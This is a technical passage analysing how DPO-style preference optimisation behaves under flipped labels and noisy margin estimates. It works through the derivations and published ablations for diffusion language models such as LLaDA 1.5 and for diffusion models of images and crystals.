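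Cho and colleagues' results on ordinary UltraFeedback data, with no added flips, support the same conclusion. Averaged over three models and seven benchmarks, the win rates against DPO were 46% for cDPO, 49% for rDPO, 50% for Dr. DPO, 57% for ROPO and 59% for PLC-DPO. UltraFeedback already contains some wrong labels, so these aren't strictly clean-data results. But ROPO and PLC-DPO beat DPO even without added flips, so a better score under noise doesn't by itself show that they have corrected the labels. Showing that would require a comparison that applies the same amount of reweighting to random pairs.

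### Hard or mislabelled?

A strongly negative margin can't show whether a pair is mislabelled or just hard, but the error rates of the annotators and the model show which is more likely. Suppose the model misranks a share h of all pairs, independently of the label errors. The model contradicts a label either because the label is wrong and the model is right, or because the label is right and the model is wrong. Among the contradicted pairs, the flipped share is

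ε(1 − h) / [ε(1 − h) + (1 − ε)h].

If 10% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.1), the share of flipped labels among the pairs where the model contradicts the label is 84% when the model misranks 2% of pairs, 50% when it misranks 10%, and 21% when it misranks 30%. Extra weight on contradicted pairs helps on average if fewer than half of them are flipped, which under these assumptions means the model makes more mistakes than the annotators. Once the annotators make more mistakes than the model, those pairs should have less weight.

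There is a good case for raising the weight of hard pairs early in training, or at least for keeping the high weight DPO gives them, because those with correct labels train the model on what it still gets wrong. Reducing their weight can also reinforce the model's existing errors. In RW-DPO, reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only the penalty and the initial DPO fit lead the method to trust the given labels over their reverse. If annotators are mostly wrong about one kind of prompt, the initial fit can learn their error, and the few correct labels can then be flagged as suspicious. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that label flips that depend on a pair's content can corrupt the initial fit.

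The case for giving contradicted pairs less weight gets stronger as the model improves, because a growing share of them then have flipped labels. Zhu and colleagues choose weights that minimise an upper bound on the gradient error caused by flips, plus a penalty for moving far from equal weights. Each token position gets a weight proportional to exp(−λ × flip probability × gradient length), where λ controls how strongly the weights vary. A doubtful label therefore loses little weight if its gradient is small and more if its gradient is large. Using the formula requires an estimate of the flip probability, and the margin provides only a rough one.

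In Luo and colleagues' language-model runs, 24% of the pairs RW-DPO flagged had actually been flipped when the flip rate was 10%, and 50% when it was 30%. Reversing all the flagged labels would therefore have made the data worse at the lower rate and no better at the higher one, which supports reducing the pairs' weight instead, as RW-DPO does. Waiting for more confident margins helps only up to a point, because a model that trains long enough can memorise the wrong labels, and the margins for those pairs then turn positive.

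Even a perfect model couldn't identify every flipped label from one annotation per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that doing so for n pairs requires true margins of about log n. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, or odds of about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the better response, and few human preferences are that one-sided. A second annotation adds information. If a label that the model contradicts has a 50% chance of being flipped, and a second annotator with an independent 10% error rate confirms it, that chance drops to 10%.

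## What changes when the margin itself is a noisy estimate?

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO use a pair's margin as evidence about its label, which works best when the margin is exact. For diffusion language models, the margin must be estimated from samples, so a correctly ranked pair sometimes looks misranked. If the true margin is 3 and the sampling error is Gaussian with standard deviation s = 2, about one estimate in fifteen falls below zero.

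Here û is the estimated margin and u is its average over the sampling noise. Then û = u + e, where the error e has mean zero and standard deviation s. In the numerical examples, e is Gaussian. Formulas and numbers in this section without a named source are new calculations from these definitions, compared with published bounds where those exist.

### Noise raises the average loss

The log-sigmoid loss is convex, so an error that lowers the margin adds more to the loss than an equal error in the other direction removes. Jensen's inequality, which holds for every convex function, gives

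E[−log σ(û)] ≥ −log σ(u),

where E is the average over the sampling noise. To estimate the difference, expand the loss around u:

−log σ(û) ≈ −log σ(u) − σ(−u)e + ½σ(u)σ(−u)e².

The term in e averages to zero and e² averages to s², so the excess loss is about ½s²σ(u)σ(−u). At u = 0, the loss without noise is 0.69. With s = 1, the approximation gives 0.82 and numerical integration gives 0.81. The approximation is poor at s = 2, where it gives 1.19 and the correct value is 1.07.

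*LLaDA 1.5* proves that noise changes the loss by at most s on average, because the slope of the loss is never steeper than 1. The excesses above, 0.11 at s = 1 and 0.37 at s = 2, are well below that limit. The paper's main theorem omits the minus sign in front of log σ, which makes the bias negative and its positive upper bound uninformative, but the appendix bounds the absolute value, so the argument still holds. The curvature of the loss is at most 1/4, which gives a tighter limit of s²/8 on the excess.

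The paper's bound of 4s² on the variance of a pair's loss is also loose. The slope of the loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the variance of the loss cannot exceed the variance of the noisy margin, which is s². At u = 0 and s = 1, the actual variance is about 0.27.

Because of this bias, two runs with the same true margins will have different loss curves if one uses more samples per estimate. Averaging over more pairs doesn't shrink the difference.

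### The weights become flatter

The average weight under noise, E[σ(−û)], has no simple closed form, but replacing the sigmoid σ(t) with a similar curve gives a good approximation. That curve is Φ(λt), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and λ = √(π/8). This value of λ gives the two curves the same slope at t = 0.

Φ(λû) is the probability that an independent standard normal variable w falls below λ(u + e), or equivalently that w − λe falls below λu. Since w − λe has variance 1 + λ²s², this probability is Φ(λu/√(1 + λ²s²)). Changing back to the sigmoid gives

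E[σ(−û)] ≈ σ(−κu), with κ = 1/√(1 + πs²/8).

The table shows the average weights from numerical integration.

| True margin u | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.127 |

At s = 2, κ is 0.62. The approximation gives 0.133 at u = 3, where the exact average is 0.130. It is less accurate at larger u, giving 0.042 instead of 0.032 at u = 5.

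A pair's weight varies a lot from step to step around these averages. At u = 3 and s = 2, half the estimates give a weight below 0.05, and about a third of the average weight comes from the one estimate in fifteen that falls below zero. A pair that the model ranks well therefore gets little weight most of the time and a large weight occasionally.

Noise also makes a pair's weight depend on how hard its margin is to estimate, which nothing in the preference labels justifies. A pair with a true margin of 3 and s = 4 gets, on average, about five times the weight of a noiseless pair with the same margin. At a true margin of −3, the noisier pair gets less weight on average.

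Flatter weights are also what a smaller β produces, and the effective value here is κβ. Since β multiplies the estimated log-ratio gap, it multiplies the noise as well. If the estimate of Δ has standard deviation d, then s = βd and

κβ = β/√(1 + πβ²d²/8),

which never exceeds about 1.6/d. With d = 10, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the effective value only from 0.085 to 0.15, and no β can take it above 0.16. The comparison with a smaller β applies to the weighting but not to the step size, because the gradient in Δ keeps the full factor β in front.

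Flatter weights slightly reduce the effect of wrong labels at a given margin. With 10% of labels flipped, flipped pairs have 45% of the total weight at u = 2 if the margins are exact, and about 28% if s = 2. But this benefit doesn't last, because noise also lets the margins grow further.

### The gradient also rewards low variance

So far s has been a fixed number, but the sampling error depends on the policy, so s changes as training changes the parameters. For Gaussian noise, the exact gradient of the average loss is

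∇E[−log σ(û)] = −E[σ(−û)]∇u + ½E[σ(û)σ(−û)]∇s².

The derivation starts from û = u + sz, where z is a standard normal variable. The average loss has slope −E[σ(−û)] in u and −E[zσ(−û)] in s. Integration by parts turns the second slope into sE[σ(û)σ(−û)]. Dividing this by 2s gives the slope in s², and the result follows from the chain rule.

The first term raises the margin with the flattened weight. The second always pushes s² down, because its coefficient is positive. It comes from the correlation between the weight σ(−û) and ∇û in the sampled gradient, −σ(−û)∇û. When an estimate is low, its weight is high, so training raises the margin most strongly on the samples that made it look small. This narrows the spread between samples. The second term would disappear if a developer computed the weight from one set of samples and ∇û from an independent set.

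At u = 0 and s = 2, reducing the variance s² by 1 lowers the average loss about as much as raising the margin u by 0.15. At u = 3, the same reduction lowers it about as much as raising u by 0.30. Reducing the variance therefore becomes more important relative to raising the margin as the model learns to rank a pair well.

In a diffusion language model, s depends on how much the estimated log-probability of a response changes with the choice of masked tokens. A policy can lower its loss by making these estimates vary less, without preferring the chosen response any more strongly. This might be harmless, but it pushes training towards policies whose margins are easier to estimate, which the annotators never asked for.

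The direction of that push depends on the sampling method. If the policy and the reference model use the same random masks, as in *LLaDA 1.5*, their estimates are identical at the start of training and s is zero. Noise appears only as the models diverge, and the variance term then tends to pull the policy back towards the reference, in addition to the restraint from β.

*LLaDA 1.5* and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) both bound the gradient error by two quantities, one for noise in the weight and one for noise in ∇û. The second stays positive even when s is zero, so the bounds overstate the bias. Noise in ∇û averages out unless it is correlated with the weight. Because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the bias from that correlation to s/4 times the standard deviation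 of ∇û. An accurate margin therefore removes the bias, though a noisy ∇û still makes individual steps erratic.

### With soft labels, the margin overshoots

For a soft label q, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the slope of the loss as σ(u) − q. With a noisy margin and fixed s, the average slope is E[σ(û)] − q. Setting it to zero and using the approximation for the weights gives

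u ≈ (1/κ) log(q/(1 − q)).

For q = 0.8, the correct margin is log 4, or about 1.4. With s = 2, the policy's exact margin settles near 2.2, which implies a preference of 90%. The noise pulls the average predicted probability towards one half, and training enlarges the margin to compensate. Measured without noise, the loss is 0.55 at this larger margin, compared with 0.50 at the correct one.

Random label flips produce the same effect. At a flip rate of 10%, the resting point moves from 2.2 to about 3.5 when s = 2. A single hard label that the model can fit separately has no finite optimum to overshoot, so noise only makes the gradient on that pair fade more slowly.

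The overshoot depends on s staying fixed. Suppose instead that noise grows in proportion to the margin, with s = 0.9u, which again gives s = 2 near u = 2.2. Increasing the margin then also increases the variance, so the second gradient term counteracts the increase in margin. For q = 0.8, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.8, well below the correct 1.4. We therefore can't tell from s at one point in training whether the final margins will be too large or too small.

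### Squared and bare sigmoid losses respond differently

With IPO's squared loss, the average is easy to compute for any zero-mean noise:

E[(û − 1)²] = (u − 1)² + s².

If s is fixed, the noise adds only a constant to the expected loss. The average weight is still 2(1 − u), and the minimum stays where it was, for both soft and hard labels. This happens because the weight is linear, so positive and negative errors cancel exactly. They don't cancel exactly under the sigmoid weight because it is curved.

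IPO loses this advantage once the variance depends on the policy. The gradient then includes ∇s² with a coefficient of 1, and for a pair at its target of u = 1 this is the only term left. With s = 0.9u, the minimum moves from u = 1 to u = 0.55. Individual steps can also be more erratic than under DPO, because the sampled weight 2(1 − û) has a standard deviation of 2s and no upper limit, whereas a sigmoid weight lies between 0 and 1.

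The bare sigmoid loss σ(−û) has the same formula as DPO's weight, so the table of average weights above also gives the average sigmoid loss. At s = 2, noise raises the average loss of a pair at u = 3 from 0.05 to 0.13 and lowers that of a pair at u = −3 from 0.95 to 0.87. Noise can bias the loss in either direction because the curve bends upwards for u > 0 and downwards for u < 0.

Noise also flattens the bare sigmoid's weights. At s = 2, the peak at u = 0 falls from 0.25 to 0.15, while the weight at u = ±3 rises from 0.045 to 0.078. Noise therefore gives badly misranked pairs a somewhat larger gradient under the bare sigmoid, whereas it gives them a smaller one under the log-sigmoid. But the variance term also changes sign for these pairs, so training can reduce the loss by making their margins noisier.

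Jindal and colleagues apply this curve to diffusion language models in a version of KTO. They estimate each response's log-ratio from ELBOs, subtract the batch average, and pass the result through a sigmoid. When the constants λ_D and λ_U are both 1, they bound the bias of the loss by s/4 and its variance by s²/16, where s is the standard deviation of the centred score after multiplication by β. At s = 2 the bias limit is 0.5, far above the biases of 0.08 in the example above. A variance limit smaller than DPO's s² is expected, because the sigmoid's maximum slope is a quarter of the log-sigmoid's.

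### Averaging the margin, the probability or the loss

A developer with several noisy estimates of one margin can average at three points in the calculation. Averaging the margins before applying the sigmoid gives −log σ(u) if there are enough samples. Averaging the probabilities gives −log E[σ(û)]. Averaging the losses gives E[−log σ(û)]. The results at s = 2 are below, where the weight is the size of the loss's slope in u with s held fixed.

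| Quantity averaged | Loss at u = −3 | Loss at 0 | Loss at 3 | Weight at −3 | Weight at 0 | Weight at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Probability | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Loss | 3.18 | 1.07 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Averaging the losses always gives the largest value, by Jensen's inequality. With Gaussian noise, averaging the probabilities gives a smaller loss than using the mean margin when the pair is misranked, and a larger one when it is well-ranked. Averaging the probabilities is also the closest match to DPO with a smaller β, because the loss is approximately −log σ(κu), and κ reduces both the slope inside the sigmoid and the factor in front of the gradient.

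Whether to average the probabilities or the margins depends on where the randomness comes from. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, train a reward model that generates a distribution of rewards for each response, on the grounds that people disagree about quality. If a randomly chosen judge draws a reward for each response from these distributions, the probability of the recorded choice is an average of sigmoids, so averaging the probabilities is correct. In that case, a margin of 2.2 with s = 2 would be the correct fit to an 80% preference, and the "overshoot" would not be an error. If the randomness is only sampling error in the policy's own margin, it doesn't reflect anyone's preference, and the margin should be averaged before applying the sigmoid.

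In practice, the choice of loss often depends on how much computation it requires. Wang and colleagues apply the log-sigmoid to individual noisy reward estimates and then average the losses. They show that this average is at least as large as the loss on the averaged probability when both use the same reward samples, but they acknowledge that minimising one is not equivalent to minimising the other. Their training estimates come from partly noised rewards and aren't exact samples from the model's final distribution, so even the inequality holds only approximately.

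The same choice arises with image generators. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends DPO to models that turn noise into an image over many steps. Lai and colleagues explain that the desired loss has an average over denoising paths inside the log-sigmoid. Computing this loss would require sampling paths that end in a given image and evaluating hundreds or thousands of steps under both the policy and the reference model. Diffusion-DPO moves the average outside the log-sigmoid, which gives an upper bound on the loss that can be estimated from single steps during training.

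The intended loss is never higher than its upper bound, but the two can have their minima in different places, as the overshoot shows. The noise in a single step can also be large. *Linear-DPO* (2026) rewrites the log-ratio over T steps as T times the average over a randomly chosen step, so a one-step estimate and its error are both multiplied by βT inside the sigmoid.

Averaging before the sigmoid gives a different expected loss from averaging after it, even with the same number of samples. Suppose a developer draws four independent estimates of a margin at u = 0, each with s = 2. Averaging them before the sigmoid reduces s to 1 and the expected loss to 0.81. Computing a loss from each estimate and averaging the losses leaves the expected loss at 1.07, however many estimates the developer adds. Averaging more losses reduces the gradient's variance but not its bias. *LLaDA 1.5* averages before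 the sigmoid, using eight samples for each ELBO by default.

### The ELBO can also be wrong on average

Everything above assumes that the errors average to zero, but the gap between an ELBO and the exact log-probability does not. *LLaDA 1.5* treats this gap as negligible for a well-trained model with continuous diffusion time, and adds that the form of the DPO loss helps reduce its effect. *GDSD* (2026) calls the gap non-negligible and links it, along with the estimation error, to worse performance and even training collapse, although the paper mainly concerns reinforcement learning, where ELBOs enter through probability ratios. According to *d-TreeRPO* (2025), the variance reduction in *LLaDA 1.5* does not explicitly account for the gap.

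Let g be the log-probability of a response minus its ELBO, which is never negative. The true margin then differs from the ELBO margin by

β[(g⁺ − g⁺_ref) − (g⁻ − g⁻_ref)],

where + marks the chosen response, − the rejected one, and "ref" the reference model. The gaps cancel completely if training leaves them unchanged. They also cancel if training changes them equally for both responses. A constant difference that doesn't cancel would act like SimPO's offset.

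Training can lower the rejected response's ELBO by widening the gap g between the log-probability and the ELBO, without making the model any less likely to write the response. At β = 0.2, the value used in *LLaDA 1.5*, widening that gap by 10 raises the ELBO margin by 2. If the margin started at zero, the pair's weight would drop from 0.50 to 0.12 with no change in the model's preference. This is less of a problem for the chosen response, because g cannot fall below zero, so raising the ELBO far enough must also raise the log-probability.

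## What has been measured in models that must sample their margins?

An ordinary language model can compute the exact log-probability of a response because it writes the tokens in one fixed order. A masked diffusion language model can fill in tokens in any order, so the exact probability of a response is a sum over all possible orders. A response of only 20 tokens has more than 10¹⁸ orders. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) avoids that sum, but it is an average over random maskings, so developers have to estimate it by sampling.

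To compute one sample, *LLaDA 1.5* draws a random number l between 1 and the response length L, masks l random tokens, and has the model predict them. It then adds up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens and multiplies the sum by L/l. The ELBO is the average of this value over all possible draws.

Single-draw estimates vary widely because a few missing tokens are much easier to predict than many. In a hypothetical 100-token response with 10 tokens masked, the model might give the correct tokens an average log-probability of −0.3. Multiplying that average by all 100 tokens gives an estimate of −30. With 90 tokens masked, the average might be −2, which gives an estimate of −200.

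The DPO margin combines four such estimates, and the sampling errors of all four can end up in it.

### Three ways to reduce the noise

*LLaDA 1.5* bounds the errors in the loss in terms of s, the standard deviation of the estimated margin. Its method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), is therefore designed to reduce s without changing the average of û.

The simplest remedy is to average more samples. With n independent samples per ELBO, the variance s² falls in proportion to 1/n.

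VRPO also spreads the samples over different masking levels, which the diffusion literature calls timesteps. Suppose a developer draws k levels and j masked copies of the response at each, so that n = kj. The variance of the margin is then

s² = V₁/k + V₂/(kj),

where V₁ measures how much the result depends on the level and V₂ how much it depends on which tokens are masked at a given level. For a fixed n the second term is constant, and the first is smallest when k = n. The best allocation is therefore one masked copy at each of n levels.

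The last remedy is to use the same masks for the policy and the reference model. In the example above, where the policy's estimates on the two masked versions are −30 and −200, the reference model might give −32 and −205. With shared masks, the estimated log-ratio is 2 or 5. With separate masks, it can be −30 + 205 = 175 or −200 + 32 = −168. The difficulty of the masked text dominates each estimate, and it cancels only if both models are given the same masks. *LLaDA 1.5* calls this antithetic sampling, though "common random numbers" is the more usual name.

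### The ablation

The experiments start from LLaDA 8B Instruct, a diffusion model already fine-tuned on written examples, and train it for one epoch on 350,000 preference pairs with β = 0.2. The table shows results for different sampling schemes; higher benchmark scores are better. GSM8K tests school mathematics and HumanEval tests programming.

| Levels × copies | Margin variance s² | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
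|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 × 1 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1, separate masks | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

The variance formula fits most of these figures. Solving it for the 4 × 1 and 1 × 4 rows gives V₁ = 6.8 and V₂ = 2.0, so the masking level contributes about three quarters of the variance of a single sample. These values predict 3.9 for the 2 × 2 row and 1.1 for the 8 × 1 row, close to the measured 4.7 and 1.0. But they predict 8.8 for a single sample, and the measured variance was 44.0. A few extreme draws could explain the excess, since the estimates come from 128 pairs with eight repetitions each. It could also have arisen if different policies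 were measured in each row.

Going from one sample to eight improved the scores on all nine benchmarks in the ablation. The 3.2-point gain on GSM8K is about twice the standard error of the difference between two independent scores on its 1,319 problems. The nine gains together are unlikely to be due to chance, although each setting has only one reported score and no repeated runs.

Using separate masks multiplied the margin variance by about 1,000. If the policy's and the reference model's estimates are about equally noisy, this implies a correlation of about 0.999 between them under shared masks. Yet the GSM8K score fell by only 0.8 points, well within the sampling error. Arena-Hard rose by 1.7 points, while HumanEval fell by 4.2, or about seven of its 164 problems. A model trained with a margin variance of 2183.7 did better on GSM8K than one trained with a variance of 44.0.

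*LLaDA 1.5* suggests that separate masks may help on some tasks by exposing the model to more varied data. That explanation is doubtful, because the policy trains on four masked copies of each response either way. The additional masks are applied only to the reference model's inputs, and that model is frozen, so it doesn't learn from them.

### Noise in the weight and noise in the gradient

A better explanation starts from the sampled gradient, −σ(−û)∇û. The reference model is frozen, so its masks affect the weight σ(−û) but not ∇û. The weight also stays between 0 and 1 however noisy the margin becomes, which is why the gradient variance rose only about fourfold when the margin variance rose a thousandfold. The gradient variance figures are approximate because they come from a single layer of the model.

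Separate masks should nevertheless have removed almost all of DPO's preference for misranked pairs. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong for every pair, the approximation with κ gives these average weights:

| Sampling scheme | s | Average weight at u = −3 | Average weight at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1 × 1 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 × 1, separate masks | 46.7 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

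With separate masks, the weight on any one step is close to 0 or 1, almost at random. Training then resembles skipping half the pairs at random and weighting the rest equally. The GSM8K score suggests that this does little harm in a single epoch. But the noise is probably uneven across pairs. In the 4 × 1 run with shared masks, the sampling variance of the loss was only 0.003, whereas a pair at u = 0 with symmetric noise of variance 2.2 would have a loss variance of at least 0.55. The noisiest pairs may therefore be ones the model already ranks by a wide margin, where the loss is almost flat.

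Jindal and colleagues make the same distinction in their analysis of ELBO-KTO, the version of KTO for diffusion language models. Their bound on the gradient bias, for λ_D = λ_U = 1, is

[β²/(6√3)] · d · G + (β/4) · d_g.

Here d is the standard deviation of a response's estimated log-ratio after subtracting the batch average, G is the largest possible length of the log-ratio's gradient, and d_g is the standard deviation of the sampled gradient. The first term is weight noise and the second is gradient noise. At β = 0.1, their coefficients are about 0.001 and 0.025, so weight noise is the larger term only if d · G is more than 26 times d_g. As in the similar bound from *LLaDA 1.5*, the second term overstates the bias.

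The *LLaDA 1.5* ablation allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of noise. The one-sample run had noisier gradients for each weight, while the run with separate masks had noisier weights. The one-sample run did worse on GSM8K and Arena-Hard but better on HumanEval. GSM8K scores also follow the gradient variance slightly more closely than the margin variance, but six runs are too few to settle which matters more.

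Jindal and colleagues also tested subtracting the batch average from every log-ratio, which their theory presents as a way to reduce noise. They trained LLaDA 8B Instruct on about 13,500 responses labelled good or bad, and used a judge model to compare the trained models with the starting model. In three settings, subtracting the average raised the win rate from 55.5% to 64.8%, from 60.6% to 65.9%, and from 57.4% to 64.7%.

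These gains of five to nine points are large, and they seem more likely to come mainly from larger gradients than from less noise. Subtracting the average moves the whole batch towards the centre of the bare sigmoid's bell-shaped weight curve, where the gradient is largest. Jindal and colleagues also mention this effect. With independent draws and a batch of eight, the subtraction reduces the variance of each log-ratio by only one eighth.

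Their best model on this dataset beat the starting model in 65.9% of comparisons, against 57.2% for the model released with *LLaDA 1.5*. Only their model had trained on examples from the same dataset as the test prompts, so the difference doesn't show that the KTO loss is more robust to noise.

### More samples or more pairs?

Eight samples per ELBO take about eight times as much computation as one. The full run in *LLaDA 1.5* used about 405 H100 GPU-hours, less than 0.5% of the computation used to pretrain the model. But every run in the ablation used the same pairs, so the ablation doesn't show whether extra samples are the best use of that computation.

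The alternative is to spend it on more pairs. In a batch of m pairs, let D be the variance of the gradient between pairs, and v the variance that one sample adds. The variance of the batch gradient is roughly

(D + v/n)/m.

If the total number of samples is fixed at mn = C, this equals (nD + v)/C, which is smallest at n = 1. New pairs therefore stabilize each step more than extra samples of the same pairs do. But new pairs don't correct the flattened weights, because that bias depends on the noise within each pair. Preference data may also be scarcer than computing time, in which case extra samples help get more out of a fixed dataset.

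*LLaDA2.0* trains its models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters on many pairs, using a single sample per ELBO. That sample may be less noisy than the one in *LLaDA 1.5*, because the later models generate text in blocks. Within a block, the model fills in masked tokens in any order, but it sees all the earlier blocks in full, so even a completely masked block has plenty of clean text before it. With blocks of one token, the model would be an ordinary left-to-right model and could compute the log-probability exactly.

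*LLaDA2.0* also uses complementary masks in supervised fine-tuning, so that each token masked in one copy is visible in the other. Using such pairs to estimate preference margins could reduce the variance further, because each lightly masked copy would be paired with a heavily masked one and their errors would partly cancel.

### In image models, every timestep gets its own weight

Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for image generators, minimises an upper bound on the intended loss by averaging over timesteps outside the log-sigmoid. If û_t is the margin at timestep t, the intended margin u is the average of û_t over timesteps. The gradient of the bound is the average of −σ(−û_t)∇û_t, so each timestep's weight, σ(−û_t), depends on its own margin instead of the pair's margin u.

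In an invented example, a pair has per-step margins of −5, −1, 3 and 7. The average margin is 1, so the intended loss gives all four timesteps a weight of 0.27. Diffusion-DPO gives them 0.99, 0.73, 0.05 and 0.001. Training then concentrates on the timesteps where the pair looks misranked, even though the model ranks it correctly overall. The average weight rises to 0.44, close to the 0.50 of a pair that the model hasn't learned at all.

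In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) describe the per-step margin for a model that generates crystal structures. At one random timestep, they measure how much better the trained model predicts the added noise than the reference model does. The margin is this improvement for the preferred crystal minus the improvement for the other one, multiplied by the number of timesteps (1,000).

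### Noisy margins can look like wrong labels

Okabe and colleagues wanted to know how many labels were reversed in a set of expert judgments about crystals. Their method gives a recorded label the same probability as the exact noisy likelihood does, but replaces the logarithm with a loss that is less sensitive to outliers. It uses pairs left out of training to fit ε and a scale for the margins.

A test of the method used 2,714 pairs whose labels were computed from a numerical score, so the correct labels were known. A fixed share of the labels was reversed at random, and ε was estimated twice, once with the one-step margin of Diffusion-DPO and once with an exact margin.

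| True flip rate | Estimate, exact margin | Estimate, one-step margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.211 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.250 |
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.311 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.383 |

The one-step margin overstated the flip rate by 0.18 to 0.21 each time. When no labels were reversed, it still gave 193 pairs a probability above 95% of being reversed, while the exact margin gave no pair a probability above 50%. On 3,504 real expert votes, the exact margin gave a flip rate of 5% (95% interval 0.8% to 9.2%), and the one-step margin gave 20%. The true rate for those votes is unknown, but the test with known labels makes the lower estimate more credible.

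This is a serious problem for methods that use margins to judge labels, such as RW-DPO and PLC-DPO. A developer who relied on the one-step margin could discount many correct labels, or set ε = 0.2 in a correction such as rDPO when the true label-flip rate is close to zero.

Sampling noise may not account for the whole error. If it acted like a second, independent set of flips at a rate of 0.211, the other three estimates would be about 0.24, 0.27 and 0.33, somewhat below the measured values. Okabe and colleagues list two further weaknesses of the one-step margin. It comes from a bound on the loss, not on the margin, and the part for atomic positions has no meaningful absolute scale. The two margins also come from differently trained networks, and a network that ranks new pairs less accurately would make more labels look wrong. Averaging the one-step margin over many timesteps before estimating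 ε would show how much of the error is due to sampling.

Okabe and colleagues can compute the margin exactly, without sampling, because they train a separate network to assign each crystal a reward r instead of fine-tuning the generator. They define the improved generator as the original one with every crystal's probability multiplied by exp(r) and then normalised. The normalising constant cancels within a pair, as in the derivation of DPO, so the margin is the difference between the two rewards.

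This moves the approximation from training to generation. To sample from the improved generator, their algorithm proposes 32 candidates at each denoising step and picks one using another network's estimate of the finished crystal's reward. The crystals follow the intended distribution only approximately. In a blind comparison, one of the researchers preferred them to the original generator's crystals 65% of the time, excluding ties.

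## What if the noise is in the reward scores that label or weight the pairs?

When a reward model or AI judge labels the preference pairs, most wrong labels fall on pairs whose two responses are similar in quality, so a single flip rate ε describes the errors poorly. Some methods also put the size of the reward gap into the loss, so an error in the gap affects the loss even when the label is right.

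### Wrong labels gather in close pairs

Suppose each score has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the gap then has a standard deviation of 0.5√2, or about 0.71. If the true gap is δ, the worse response gets the higher score with probability Φ(−δ/0.71), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| True gap δ | Wrong labels | Resting margin | Average weight at rest |
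|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 8% | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 6.1 | 0.005 |

The last two columns assume that DPO learns one shared margin for many pairs with the same true gap. This margin settles at the log-odds that a label is correct, so pairs with a small true gap end up with a small margin and keep a high weight. Half of that weight comes from wrong labels. Once the margins settle, a pair with a true gap of 0.5 has almost 80 times the weight of a pair with a true gap of 2.

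If the true gaps in a dataset are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scorer mislabels 20% of the pairs. A uniform flip rate of 20% would put every pair's resting margin at 1.4, which is too high for pairs with the smallest gaps and much too low for those with the largest. Corrections based on the average rate have the same problem. At ε = 0.2, rDPO adds 0.33 to every pair's weight, but the correct amount is 0.46 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.002 for a gap of 2.

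The bare sigmoid loss is more robust. Flips multiply its average loss for a pair by 1 − 2ε, a factor of 0.52 at a true gap of 0.5 and almost 1 at a gap of 2. Score noise therefore gives pairs with wide gaps relatively more weight, but it doesn't reverse the average gradient for any pair.

A wrong label on a close pair also does less damage by itself, because the response it promotes is only slightly worse. But the damage adds up if the errors share a cause. For example, a scorer that slightly overrates long responses will mislabel many close pairs in favor of the longer one, and the model can learn to write longer responses.

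Real scorers also make large mistakes that this Gaussian model practically rules out. In Huang and colleagues' example, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, which would require an error of almost nine standard deviations. Scoring the pair again with the same reward model wouldn't help, because it would return the same scores. But an error that raises both scores equally cancels in the gap.

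### Noise makes soft labels too soft and large gaps too large

A developer can use the size of the gap by turning it into a soft label, σ(measured gap). At a true gap of 2, the correct soft label is 0.88. With a gap error of 0.71, the average label falls to 0.86, and with a gap error of 2 it falls to 0.78. The factor κ from the analysis of margin noise also describes this shrinkage. Here the noise is in the target, so it makes the policy's margin undershoot the true gap, whereas noise in the policy's own margin made it overshoot. With a gap error of 2, the margin settles near 1.2 instead of 2.

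Large measured gaps also tend to overstate the true gaps, because a measured gap is more likely to be large when the error points in the same direction as the true difference. In the dataset above, the true gaps have a variance of 1 and the errors add 0.5, so the measured gaps have a variance of 1.5. The best estimate of a true gap is the measured gap divided by 1.5, so a measured gap of 3 means a true gap of about 2.

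The soft label for a measured gap of 3 is 0.95, but the true preference among such pairs averages only 0.87. This is consistent with the shrinkage towards one half, because soft labels are too soft on average among pairs with the same true gap but too confident on average among pairs with the same large measured gap. A model that generalises across similar pairs averages out the errors and learns margins that are too small. A model that memorises each pair's label learns margins that are too large for the pairs with the largest measured gaps. Dividing every measured gap by 1.5 would correct the memorising model's large margins but make the generalising model's margins even smaller.

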